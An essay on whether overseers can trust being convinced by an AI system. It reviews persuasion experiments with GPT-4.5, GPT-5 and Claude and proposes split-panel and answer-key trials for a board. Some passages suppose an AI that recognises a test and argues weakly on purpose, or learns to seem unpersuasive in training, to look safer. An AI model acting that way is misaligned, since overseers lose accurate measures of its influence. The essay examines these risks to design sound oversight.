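Some conspiracy theories turn out to be true, so Costello and colleagues couldn't be certain which side was true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* avoids this problem by using known-answer claims, meaning claims whose truth the organisers of a test know and the listener doesn't. It describes four experiments with 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asks whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The psychologists picked questions that people get right only about half the time.

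Participants answered all the questions, said how confident they were in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed made-up claims. They counted a success when a participant who had chosen the other answer switched to the adviser's.

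Across all four experiments, the AI advisers succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71 per cent when they argued for the wrong one. These figures include only conversations in which the adviser's past record couldn't have affected the comparison. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio.

| Persuader and listener | Success with truths | Success with falsehoods | Likelihood ratio | Listener who began at 50%, if convinced |
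|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, all four experiments | 81% | 71% | 1.1 | 53% |
| The same, listener 50% confident in the other answer (estimate) | 83% | 82% | 1.0 | 50% |
| The same, listener 90% confident in the other answer (estimate) | 77% | 60% | 1.3 | 56% |
| GPT-5, last conversation of the fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Human persuaders, last conversation of the fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 66% |

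If GPT-5 convinced an undecided director, she would be justified in being 55 per cent confident, though she might feel far surer. In the first experiment, people's average confidence in their answer to the last question rose from 21 per cent before the conversation to 76 per cent after it, but they were right no more often.

The truth advantage depends on what the listener already knows. People who had the right answer became much harder to talk out of it as their confidence rose, while people who had the wrong answer were nearly as easy to correct when sure as when guessing. A listener who isn't confident has no way to catch the false case, so it works as well as the true one. The directors are presumably in that position with the analyses they can't check. Confidence wasn't a reliable sign of knowledge, since 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were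 wrong.

Discussing a question with GPT-4.5 seems to have given people some information about the truth that its answer alone didn't. In the third experiment, some people received only a one-line hint that named the adviser's answer. In the early rounds, without being told whether they had been right, they followed true hints 25 per cent of the time and false ones 32 per cent. In full conversations under the same conditions, the rates were 81 and 48 per cent.

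Some falsehoods were also too hard to defend. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, and when the researchers told an AI adviser to argue for day five, it conceded more than half the time. Before the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the questions that caused the most concessions, and GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations.

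Two of the findings in the table are less certain than they look. The AI advisers' overall advantage falls just short of statistical significance without the 12 conversations in which they conceded. The fourth experiment was too small to establish that people have a larger truth advantage than GPT-5, although the gap between their figures is wide.

If human persuaders do have a larger advantage when arguing for the truth, it may come from their discomfort with arguing for something they don't believe. They first answered the questions themselves and were then assigned a side regardless of their answers. Persuaders who had to argue against their own answer succeeded 74 per cent of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26 per cent when it was false. When they argued for what they believed, the rates were 56 and 43 per cent, a ratio of only 1.3.

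This also makes the AI advisers' small advantage harder to interpret. The right answer was always the one the model would have given if simply asked. GPT-5 may therefore be more convincing when it argues for its own view, and the true side may have benefited only because GPT-5 knew the answers. If so, an AI system that was honestly mistaken about publishing the weights would be slightly more convincing when it argued for the mistake.

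### Paid persuaders and paid listeners

An earlier experiment appears to show a much larger truth advantage. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, including trivia, optical illusions and forecasts, and earned money for right answers. Most had a partner in a chat window, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. Human partners earned a bonus when they succeeded.

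Quiz takers gave Claude's answer 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.9. For the human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent, a ratio of 2.4. If an answer had even odds of being right beforehand, being convinced of it would raise that probability to 66 per cent with Claude and 71 per cent with a human persuader. These results suggest that being convinced by Claude would be a considerably better sign that an answer is right than being convinced by GPT-5.

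Most of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues counted every answer that matched the persuader's, including answers the quiz taker would have given anyway. Suppose a quiz taker who gets 65 per cent of questions right ignores the persuader. She will agree with a truthful persuader 65 per cent of the time and a deceptive one 35 per cent, a ratio of 1.9 even though nobody has persuaded her. The later experiments counted only people who had first given the opposite answer, which isolates the effect of the conversation. They also used harder questions and paid nothing for correct answers, so participants knew less about the answers and had less reason to try.

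In both sets of experiments, the AI system was more persuasive than people, and its advantage was larger when it argued for falsehoods. Claude beat the paid persuaders by 3.5 percentage points when it argued for right answers and by 10.3 when it argued for wrong ones. GPT-5 beat its human rivals by 13 and 30 points respectively. The toxicologist in the invented example had the same problem. Because her persuader was more likely to convince her of any claim, true or false, being convinced was weaker evidence that the claim was true.

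The quiz also gives a rough answer to the director's question, because chance decided which answer Claude argued for on each item. Quiz takers rejected Claude's answer about 11 per cent of the time when it was right and 54 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Even if no quiz taker would have rejected both answers to the same item, these rejections account for only 66 per cent of cases. So in at least 34 per cent of cases, the quiz taker would have given whichever answer Claude argued for. The share can't be higher than 46 per cent, because quiz takers accepted Claude's answer only that often when it was wrong.

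So Claude could have led quiz takers to the opposite answer in between a third and a half of cases. The same calculation gives 20 to 35 per cent for the human persuaders. Some of these answers were surely guesses that the quiz taker didn't care about and wouldn't act on.

### What listeners learn from an adviser's mistakes

A board that has worked with an AI system for years might hope to know when to believe it. The four experiments tested whether people learn this from an adviser's record. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 was right in its first four conversations with some people and wrong in all four with others, and the researchers revealed the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, it convinced 95 per cent of the first group and 61 per cent of the second. Listeners had learned something from its record, but it still convinced most of the people it had misled four times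 in a row.

The second experiment was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The adviser with the perfect record convinced 90 per cent of people, and the one that had always been wrong convinced 89 per cent. The third experiment repeated the comparison on questions that people had answered correctly and were almost sure about, and randomly assigned who got feedback. With feedback, the good adviser talked 67 per cent of people out of the right answer and the bad one talked 21 per cent out of it. Without feedback, the good adviser succeeded with 38 per cent and the bad one with 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

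People started out trusting the AI adviser and lowered their trust only when feedback showed that it was wrong. Without feedback, they resisted false answers better than true ones in the early conversations, but this didn't make them warier of the adviser later. When asked why the bad adviser had been wrong, people who had received feedback thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

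Feedback can also mislead people. After GPT-4.5 had given four correct answers in the first experiment, it convinced people of a false answer 96 per cent of the time. Their trust was reasonable, but the side GPT-4.5 argued was still chosen at random, so its record didn't help them judge the last question. The nine directors could be in the same position if their system had always been right about things they could check, such as quarterly sales, and they trusted it just as much about the effects of publishing the weights, which they won't learn for years, if ever.

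### Why AI systems persuade, and whether it's good news

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of what makes these systems persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to move them towards a position the researchers had picked. The researchers told the models to use various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Adapting the case to the individual added less than half a point.

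Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share that was accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because another model that was told to use invented information made more false claims but was no more convincing. The models apparently made more false claims because they were making so many claims overall.

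That is bad for a listener who tries to judge a case by how many good points support it. If the director knew that the system could find five good points when publishing was right and only three when it was wrong, she could learn from the number it made. She would learn nothing from that number if the system could produce 25 plausible points for either side.

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also point to the quantity of information. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even though these experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems stayed ahead even after the experts had practised against the AI that beat them, but the coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. A board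 might therefore remove much of its system's edge by making it write as briefly and slowly as a person. These experiments didn't test whether that would also raise its truth advantage.

The psychologist Tom Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, thinks results like those on the 707 issues are good news. In his view, AI systems persuade as people do, with evidence and arguments rather than magic words, and the tricks that psychologists recommend matter less. He expects people to stop trusting models if they spread lies, and he points out that anyone who hears a case from a model will probably hear the other side elsewhere, especially during an election. He adds that books full of lies have long existed without ending human reason.

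Stafford's point about evidence is right but incomplete. A listener has a much better chance against a false statement of fact than against hypnosis, because she can check it. But GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims, so a factual case can still mislead. The experiments without feedback show that Stafford's expectation that liars will lose their audience holds only where people find out they were misled. He also accepts that a model that makes claims without regard to their truth fits the formal definition of bullshit, though he thinks it would lose people's trust in the long run.

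His point about hearing the other side has some support. In one of the three experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month after the conversations, presumably because other influences had pulled people back. A board that votes at the end of the fortnight doesn't have a month for this to happen, and if its discussions are confidential, the directors may not hear the other side at all.

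### Training a model to convince people only of truths

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments more than halved its ability to promote conspiracy theories and barely changed its ability to refute them. Whoever controls an AI system can therefore give it an advantage in arguing for the truth, at least on some subjects. But an instruction is easy to delete, and a more ambitious proposal is to train models to be good at convincing people of truths and bad at convincing them of falsehoods.

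Ordinary training can make a model better at convincing people of falsehoods. If developers want a model to get better at moral philosophy, for example, the obvious method is to have philosophers grade its arguments and to reward the ones they like. That teaches the model to write arguments that philosophers find convincing, some of which will be wrong. Under the proposal, trainers would also use questions whose answers they could prove, and would penalise the model whenever it got a human judge to accept a wrong answer.

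This is only a sketch, and there are good reasons to doubt it would work. Trainers can penalise only the errors they recognise, but overseers most need protection on questions without known answers. The model might learn to tell which questions trainers can check and be careful only on those. It might also learn to seem unpersuasive in training. On the other hand, models trained to behave badly in one narrow way sometimes start behaving badly in other ways, so a good habit might spread too.

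Even if the training worked perfectly, it would only stop the system from persuading people of claims the system believed were false. The system would argue as well as before for claims it mistakenly believed. A board would still gain a lot, because it would no longer have to worry that an executive had told the system which side to take.

### From five minutes to a fortnight

The directors talked with their system for two weeks, while the conversations about physics and probability lasted just over a minute on average and the political ones about nine minutes. Longer conversations might raise the truth advantage, because contradictions have more chances to appear in a false case, or lower it, because the system has more time to learn what each director finds convincing. The existing evidence doesn't settle this. In the second of the four experiments, slightly fewer people gave in during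 longer conversations, and in the others length made no clear difference.

The companies that made GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have since released more capable models. If more persuasive systems continue to gain more with falsehoods than with truths, a current system would have a ratio closer to 1 than those in the table. This prediction is quite uncertain because it extrapolates from two comparisons between AI systems and people.

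The type of question matters more. A listener who is wrong about the sourdough starter can work out the answer herself once somebody explains the doubling. She can't work out for herself whether criminals will misuse a model in three years' time, or how much risk is acceptable. The political issues are more like the board's question, but they have no answer key, so Hackenburg and colleagues could measure how far opinions moved but not whether they moved towards the truth. The forecasts in Liu and colleagues' quiz come closest to the board's problem, and they made up only about a third of the questions.

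These rates are also averages, and people differ widely. Some quiz takers followed Claude on one question in ten and others on every question. A success rate of 71 per cent with falsehoods could mean that everyone is fooled about seven times in ten, or that seven people in ten are always fooled and the other three never are. The directors would need to know which kind of listener each of them is, and they might not be able to judge that from their qualifications. In the first three experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more often right at the start, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were a little harder to persuade.

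## How can the test be run on a group of overseers?

The nine directors have already heard the system argue, but people who haven't can help answer the director's question. The board first has to choose between two measurements, which are easy to confuse because the system argues both sides in each. The first is how often the system could have convinced people of the opposite view about publishing the weights. This only requires counting what people come to believe, so nobody needs to know whether publishing is right. The second is the system's truth advantage on claims of this kind, which requires an answer key.

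A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. A weak persuader might convince one person in five of anything it argued, true or false. A board might feel safe because at most one person in five could have been convinced of whichever side the system argued. But for the people it did convince, being convinced would be no evidence that the claim was true, because the system succeeds as often with falsehoods as with truths.

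### The split panel

To make the first measurement, the board could recruit 40 people who resemble its directors, such as directors of other companies and retired regulators, and give them the same background papers. Each person writes down how likely they think it is that publishing is right. Then 20 of them, chosen at random, hear the system argue for publishing, and the other 20 hear it argue against. Afterwards everyone writes down a new estimate. Both estimates are private, because people who have announced a view may stick to it out of pride.

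The organisers should decide in advance what counts as a conviction, such as being at least 90 per cent sure and willing to vote accordingly. Anyone who was already that sure doesn't count, because the system's case can't have produced the belief. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, similarly define the persuasion rate as the share of people who act after receiving a message, among those who would not have acted without it. This leaves out what they call "preaching to the converted".

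Suppose the case for publishing convinces 16 of its 20 listeners and the case against convinces 14 of its 20. Ignoring sampling error, the first case would convince 80 in every 100 such people and the second would convince 70. The system could therefore have convinced between 50 and 70 of those 100 people of whichever side it argued. The upper limit is 70 because the case against convinces only 70 people. The lower limit is 50 because, even if the case against convinces all 20 people whom the case for publishing doesn't, it must also convince 50 of the other 80.

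If the two cases convince shares *p* and *q* of the panel, the share who would be convinced by whichever case they heard is at least *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) applies the same limits to medicine, where a researcher might want to know how many patients would recover whether or not they took a drug.

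A director whom the system has convinced that publishing is right should be compared with the 80 people it convinced of the same thing, rather than all 100. If she is like the panel, the chance that the system could have convinced her of the opposite is between 50 in 80 and 70 in 80, or roughly 63 to 88 per cent.

### Why the exact share stays unknown

The panel's results fit two quite different populations, and everything in between:

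| Of 100 people | Either case would convince them | Only the case for | Only the case against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible share | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Highest possible share | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

In both populations, the case for publishing convinces 80 people and the case against convinces 70. Each panel member hears only one case, so nobody finds out how that person would have responded to the other. Recruiting 40,000 people instead of 40 would not help. *What's the Harm?* (2022), a paper on estimating how many people a treatment hurts, calls such a quantity unidentifiable because even infinite data can't determine its value.

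Zhang and Richardson point out that a cross-over study, in which the same people receive both treatments, could supply the missing information. That works for a painkiller because its effect wears off. The effect of an argument may last, so hearing one case may change how someone responds to the other.

Jun and Lee obtain an exact figure by assuming that a message never puts off anyone who would have acted without it. A similar assumption would give the board an exact figure if every panel member had to vote yes or no at the end. The 20 people in the table whom neither case convinces would then have to vote against publishing after hearing the case for it, and for publishing after hearing the case against. If nobody would do this, the share is exactly 50 per cent. But the panel measures firm belief, and a reasonable person might stay unsure after hearing either case, so the range from 50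 to 70 per cent is safer.

Knowing something about the panel members can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* applies the limits separately to each kind of person. Suppose half the panel leaned towards publishing at the start. The case for might convince 90 per cent of that half and the case against 50 per cent, so between 40 and 50 per cent of them could be convinced by either case. In the half that leaned against publishing, the rates might be 70 and 90 per cent, which gives a range of 60 to 70 per cent. The overall rates are still 80 and 70 per cent, but the range for the whole panel is now 50 to 60 per cent.

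Sampling error matters more than any of this when the panel is small. With 20 people on each side, the lower limit of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the true limit might be as low as 23 per cent. With 200 on each side, the margin falls to about 8 points.

Even a small group can give an informative result if that result is very one-sided. On its next big question, the board could split before anyone has heard the system, with four directors hearing one case and five the other. If the system convinced all nine of the case they heard, the board could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least four in ten people like its directors were open to either side. The directors would have to stay apart until they had written down their views, and then hear the other case before voting.

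### What a split panel tells the board

The result can depend heavily on what counts as being convinced. The conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues are close to a split panel, except that each participant chose the theory. In the first experiment, GPT-4o's success rate at producing shifts of 40 points was 8 per cent in the direction where it did worse, so it could have moved at most 8 per cent of people that far in either direction, and perhaps none. The quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted people as convinced if their answer matched Claude's, and the same calculation gave a third to nearly a half of people.

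If the share is high, the directors' conviction can still have value, because the system may have chosen its side through good analysis. But little of that value can come from how well the system argued. Of the panel's two rates, 80 and 70 per cent, one must be the system's success rate when arguing for a truth and the other its rate when arguing for a falsehood. Its truth advantage on this question is therefore either 8/7 or 7/8, both close to 1.

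If the rates had been 90 and 20 per cent, the truth advantage would have been either 4.5 or about 0.2, depending on which side was right, and the panel couldn't have told the board which side that was. People might resist the case against publishing because it is wrong, or because they dislike being told to give up something exciting. To find out whether the system's listeners tend to favour the right side or the pleasant one, the board has to use questions that somebody can answer.

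### Trials with an answer key

To measure the truth advantage, the organisers can run an assigned-side trial on questions with known answers. They might collect 60 questions with two possible answers each, then have the system argue for the right answer on 30 chosen at random and the wrong answer on the other 30. A different listener hears each case, and the organisers count how many are convinced.

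Suppose listeners accept 24 of the 30 true claims and 18 of the 30 false ones. The truth advantage is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or 1.33. The standard method for estimating how much luck could have affected this ratio uses logarithms, which put ratios of 2 and one half at equal distances on either side of a ratio of 1.

1. The natural logarithm of 1.33 is 0.288.
2. Its standard error is the square root of (1/24 − 1/30 + 1/18 − 1/30), which is 0.175.
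3. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.055 to 0.630.
4. Turning those back into ratios gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.95 to 1.88.

With ten times as many claims and the same success rates, the standard error falls to 0.055 and the interval narrows to about 1.20 to 1.49.

| Trial | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Ratio | 95% interval | Director who began at 50%, if convinced |
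|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 claims | 24 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 1.33 | 0.95 to 1.88 | 57% (49% to 65%) |
| 600 claims | 240 of 300 | 180 of 300 | 1.33 | 1.20 to 1.49 | 57% (54% to 60%) |

The small trial's result fits both a ratio of 1 and a ratio of nearly 1.9, so the board can't tell whether the system has any truth advantage. The large trial shows that it has one. But the larger trial doesn't make a conviction stronger evidence, and a director who knew its result would still be only 57 per cent sure that the conviction was true.

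The small trial is enough for some decisions. A board that starts at even odds and won't publish unless it is 90 per cent sure needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 9. The trial's sixty claims are enough to show that being convinced by this system has a ratio far below 9, at least if the system would have argued for publishing whatever the facts were.

If the system picks its own side, the organisers can use the same questions to measure how often it picks the true one, by asking for its answer before telling it which side to argue. If it is right on 45 of the 60, the odds that it has chosen the true side are 3 to 1, and multiplying by 1.33 gives a ratio of 4. A director who began at even odds could then be 80 per cent sure, mostly because of the system's choice of side. Recording the system's own answers also helps the organisers check whether it argues better for truths or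 merely for whatever it believes, which the published trials couldn't distinguish.

Doctors judge a medical test in much the same way, by how many times more often it is positive in sick people than in healthy ones. *Compbdt*, which describes software for comparing such tests, cites a comparison of 73 ways to calculate a confidence interval for this kind of ratio. The formula that performed best was more complicated than the textbook one, and a board with only 60 claims should probably use it.

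Asking 20 people to judge the same 60 claims would not produce 1,200 independent results, because people are much easier to persuade of some claims than of others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the share of people who answered correctly without help ranged from 19 to 88 per cent across the 30 questions. Guessing also distorts the count. The psychologists estimated that someone who is only 20 per cent confident in her answer would switch by chance 40 per cent of the time. Such switching happens equally often with true and false claims, so it pulls the ratio towards 1. Counting only firm convictions should remove most of it.

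### Choosing questions that resemble the disputed one

A truth advantage on questions about billiard balls may be weak evidence of one on questions about publishing a model's weights. Researchers who consult experts on uncertain quantities have faced this problem for decades. In Roger Cooke's classical model, each expert answers the target questions, which nobody can settle, and calibration questions, whose answers the researchers have or will soon have. Each expert's score on the calibration questions determines how much weight their answers to the target questions get.

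Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn against using general-knowledge questions for this, such as the population of Venice. Experts do no better than other people on such questions, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own fields. Colson and Cooke recommend questions closely related to the targets, with answers from unpublished data or forthcoming reports.

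In one of their examples, researchers asked nine experts what the fisheries and water systems of the American Great Lakes would have been like if ocean-going ships had never brought in invasive species. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so the experts also answered 13 calibration questions on matters such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006, before the official figures came out. Seven of the nine scored too badly for their answers to count. All nine had strong professional credentials, which suggests that a board shouldn't pick its most reliable listeners by their qualifications.

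A board could write similar questions, such as whether an outside team stripped the safeguards from an earlier published model within a month, or what an unreleased laboratory test found. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) distinguishes domain questions, which come from the experts' own field, from adjacent ones, which are less closely related. Questions about published models would be domain questions here, and ones about quarterly sales would be adjacent at best. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, cautions that scores may have little validity when the calibration questions don't represent the target.

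Questions that resemble the disputed one also tend to resemble one another. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines three studies in which many calibration questions concerned the same quantity in different regions or years. By Calleo's estimate, 18 to 21 such questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. If the board's 60 claims overlapped to the same degree, the interval would widen from 0.95–1.88 to roughly 0.86–2.06. Adding more such questions eventually stops helping. In the format Calleo studied, if every pair of questions had a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them could carry more information than about 15 unrelated ones.

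The truth advantage measured on known-answer claims is also more likely to overstate the advantage on the disputed claim than to understate it. Organisers can use only questions whose answers are known, and those are probably easier for listeners to check too. Published trials suggest that the truth advantage shrinks when listeners know little. If the trial gives a ratio of 1.33, a director should therefore expect a ratio between 1 and 1.33 for the claim about publishing the weights.

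One part of her question, how much risk the company is entitled to take, will never have an answer that can be checked, but a split panel works as well on that part as on any other. If the board separated the forecasts from the question of acceptable risk, it could find out which of the two accounted for most of the system's success.

Another way to connect the measurements is to run a split panel on each known-answer question and note which side convinced more people. Suppose the true side did so on 40 questions out of 60. If the question of whether to publish is like those 60, then more people accepting the case for publishing than the case against would be evidence for publishing, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. The board would then be using the panel's verdict as evidence in its own right, and that evidence would be no better than the known-answer questions it was based on.

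### Keeping the two sides equal

The contrary case has to come from a persuader with the same skill, time and information, or the panel's results will reflect the difference in preparation. Skill and time are easy to equalise when one AI system argues both sides under instructions that differ only in the conclusion. Costello and colleagues also had a second model judge whether GPT-4o was trying to persuade. In their first experiment, it judged that GPT-4o had tried in 97 per cent of the conversations that promoted a theory and 98 per cent of those that attacked one. However, a capable system might make a weak effort look like a strong one.

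Information is harder to balance between the two sides. The system's case for publishing rests on analyses the company carried out, perhaps because someone hoped to publish. If nobody studied the dangers as closely, the case against publishing will sound weak even if it is right. The organisers should let the system request new analyses for either side before the panel meets.

Time also limits how realistic a trial can be. The directors heard the system for two weeks. At two weeks per claim, one panel would need more than two years to test 60 claims, while twenty panels working in parallel would need six weeks. If the organisers allow only an hour per claim, the trial will show only what the system can do in an hour.

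### Listeners who talk, and listeners who leave

Members of a split panel shouldn't talk to each other before they record their final views. If someone who heard the case for publishing talks to someone who heard the case against, each has heard a little of both. Conversation within one half makes its members' views less independent. If one confident member of a group of 20 wins over others, so that 16 end up convinced, that is closer to one result than to 16.

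Real boards talk, however, and discussion might expose a bad argument or spread it. To find out, the organisers would have to assign whole boards to one side or the other. Ten boards of nine people would count as ten observations, not ninety. If members answered privately before and after the discussion, their answers would show which way it had moved them.

Persuading a listener of one claim can also change their belief in others. Costello and colleagues found that changing people's belief in one conspiracy theory shifted their belief in others that the conversation hadn't mentioned. A listener in a known-answer trial should therefore hear only a few claims, on unrelated subjects, and the organisers should correct any false ones at the end.

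People who leave early can badly distort a panel's results, because those who find a case unconvincing have the most reason to go. Suppose 25 people, not 20, began hearing the case for publishing, and five walked out. The organisers see 16 convinced out of the 20 who stayed. The true rate could be anywhere from 64 per cent (16 in 25), if the system would have convinced none of the five, to 84 per cent (21 in 25), if it would have convinced them all. With nobody missing from the other half, the share of people open to either side could then be anywhere from 34 to 70 per cent, instead of 50 to 70. Economists face the same difficulty with wages. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) explains that they can observe wages only for people who have jobs, although the programme they are studying may affect who gets one.

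Some panel members will stay but hardly listen. Jun and Lee discuss a similar problem in an experiment that gave households free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*, where it was hard to tell who had read it. If few people read a newspaper, its effect on everyone who received it is a poor measure of how persuasive it is to a reader. A board is likely to listen closely, so the organisers should record how much of the case each panel member took in.

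### A persuader that recognises the test

An AI system may be able to tell a trial from a real decision, partly because boards rarely ask it to argue for an arbitrary side. A system trying to keep the board's trust could then argue badly for falsehoods, to make its truth advantage look large, or argue badly against publishing, to make the directors look hard to sway.

Both tricks make the system look safer than it is. A system can hide its ability to persuade more easily than it can fake an ability it lacks, so the board can trust an alarming result more than a reassuring one. If a split panel finds that at least half its members were open to either side, and the system was holding back, then the real share is higher. Similarly, a truth advantage near 1 is more believable than a large one.

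The organisers can make trials harder to recognise by using questions from the board's ordinary business whose answers will be known within weeks, and asking the system for advice in the usual way. The directors would learn how often it chose the right side when it had no particular reason to suspect a test, but not how well it could have argued for the wrong side. A system that reasons better than the directors could still distinguish these questions from one like whether to publish the weights, where the right answer may never be known.

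## How can the test be run on one person?

A split panel can show that people like a convinced director have, say, a 63 to 88 per cent chance of being open to the opposite case, but not whether she is.

Nobody can return her to the day before the fortnight began, so she needs a substitute. She can ask herself what she would have thought, or listen to the opposite case now. Someone can also build a model of her and try the opposite case on it. But if the overseer is an AI model, its operators can return it to its earlier state.

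### Asking herself

The easiest way to answer the director's question is to think about it honestly. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested how well people do this. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of the six answers, chosen at random, along with a moral dilemma. In one version, a person can switch a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

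In both versions, people leaned towards the advice they had read, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Its effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or to a moral advisor. Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

Chance decided which advice each person read, so without advice the two groups should have judged about alike. But when people reported what they would have thought on their own, the groups still disagreed, in most comparisons by about as much as before. Many people must have adopted the argument they happened to read and mistaken it for their own opinion.

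The researchers analysed only the 767 people who could say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. Those people may have paid more attention to the advice than the rest, so its effect on everyone who saw it could be smaller. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two follow-up studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as expert advice, but it didn't affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant.

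The wording of the question may help a little. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, warn that people asked how much they have changed their minds often answer a different question. Asking what they would have thought without the persuasion reduces this bias. But when Krügel and colleagues asked roughly that, people still underestimated the effect.

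A director's answer is therefore weak evidence if she says she would have resisted the opposite case, and stronger evidence if she says it could have convinced her. Suppose that 95 per cent of people whom the opposite case could not have convinced say they would have resisted it, and so do 75 per cent of those whom it could have convinced. If the director had a 75 per cent chance of being in the second group, saying she would have resisted lowers that chance only to about 70 per cent. Admitting that the system could have convinced her of the opposite raises it to about 94 per cent.

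She might do slightly better to ask a colleague, because people seem to see this weakness more readily in someone else. Only 67 per cent of participants thought the other people in the study would have made the same judgement without advice, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

### Good reasons for the wrong answer

A director who doubts her own answer will probably go back over her reasons for publishing and find them good. This will reassure her more than it should, because *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) showed that people can give good reasons for an opinion they have just rejected.

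Researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which came off and stuck to the back of the clipboard when the person turned the page. Underneath were reversed versions of those statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor everybody's email now seemed to have agreed that they should. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two to statements that had been reversed.

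Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. When explaining their answers, 53 per cent of participants argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said, in the unanimous judgement of three raters who didn't know the original answers. Participants did have real opinions on these subjects, since the reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People who said they had strong moral convictions were no better at noticing. Reversals of more extreme answers were easier to catch, but people still missed nearly a third of those at the very ends of the scale.

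Later experiments found the same effect, known as choice blindness, but its size varies widely. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people corrected 61 per cent of the reversals, although 72 per cent of participants missed at least one of three. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that people corrected 12 per cent in one experiment and 41 per cent in another, possibly because few people expect the text on a paper form to change, while most have seen a computer malfunction. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found that people were less confident in the reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, so some trace of the original opinion may survive.

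Nobody was trying to persuade these people, so the experiments don't show that an AI system could have reversed their views. They show that a director who fluently defends publishing might have defended the opposite just as fluently. The participants also trusted the written form over their own memories. A board should therefore have its directors write down their views before the system starts arguing, and keep the records where the system can't alter them. The records would show how far each director moved, but not how far an argument for the opposite view would have moved her.

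### Hearing the opposite case afterwards

The directors could postpone the vote and have the system spend a second fortnight arguing against publishing. This tests the real director on a real case, but she will have changed since she heard the first arguments.

The order of messages can change their influence, which psychologists call an order effect. The first case may have an advantage because the person has already told her colleagues what she thinks and learned the standard replies to objections. The second may have an advantage because it is fresher in her memory and the persuader can use it to answer the first point by point.

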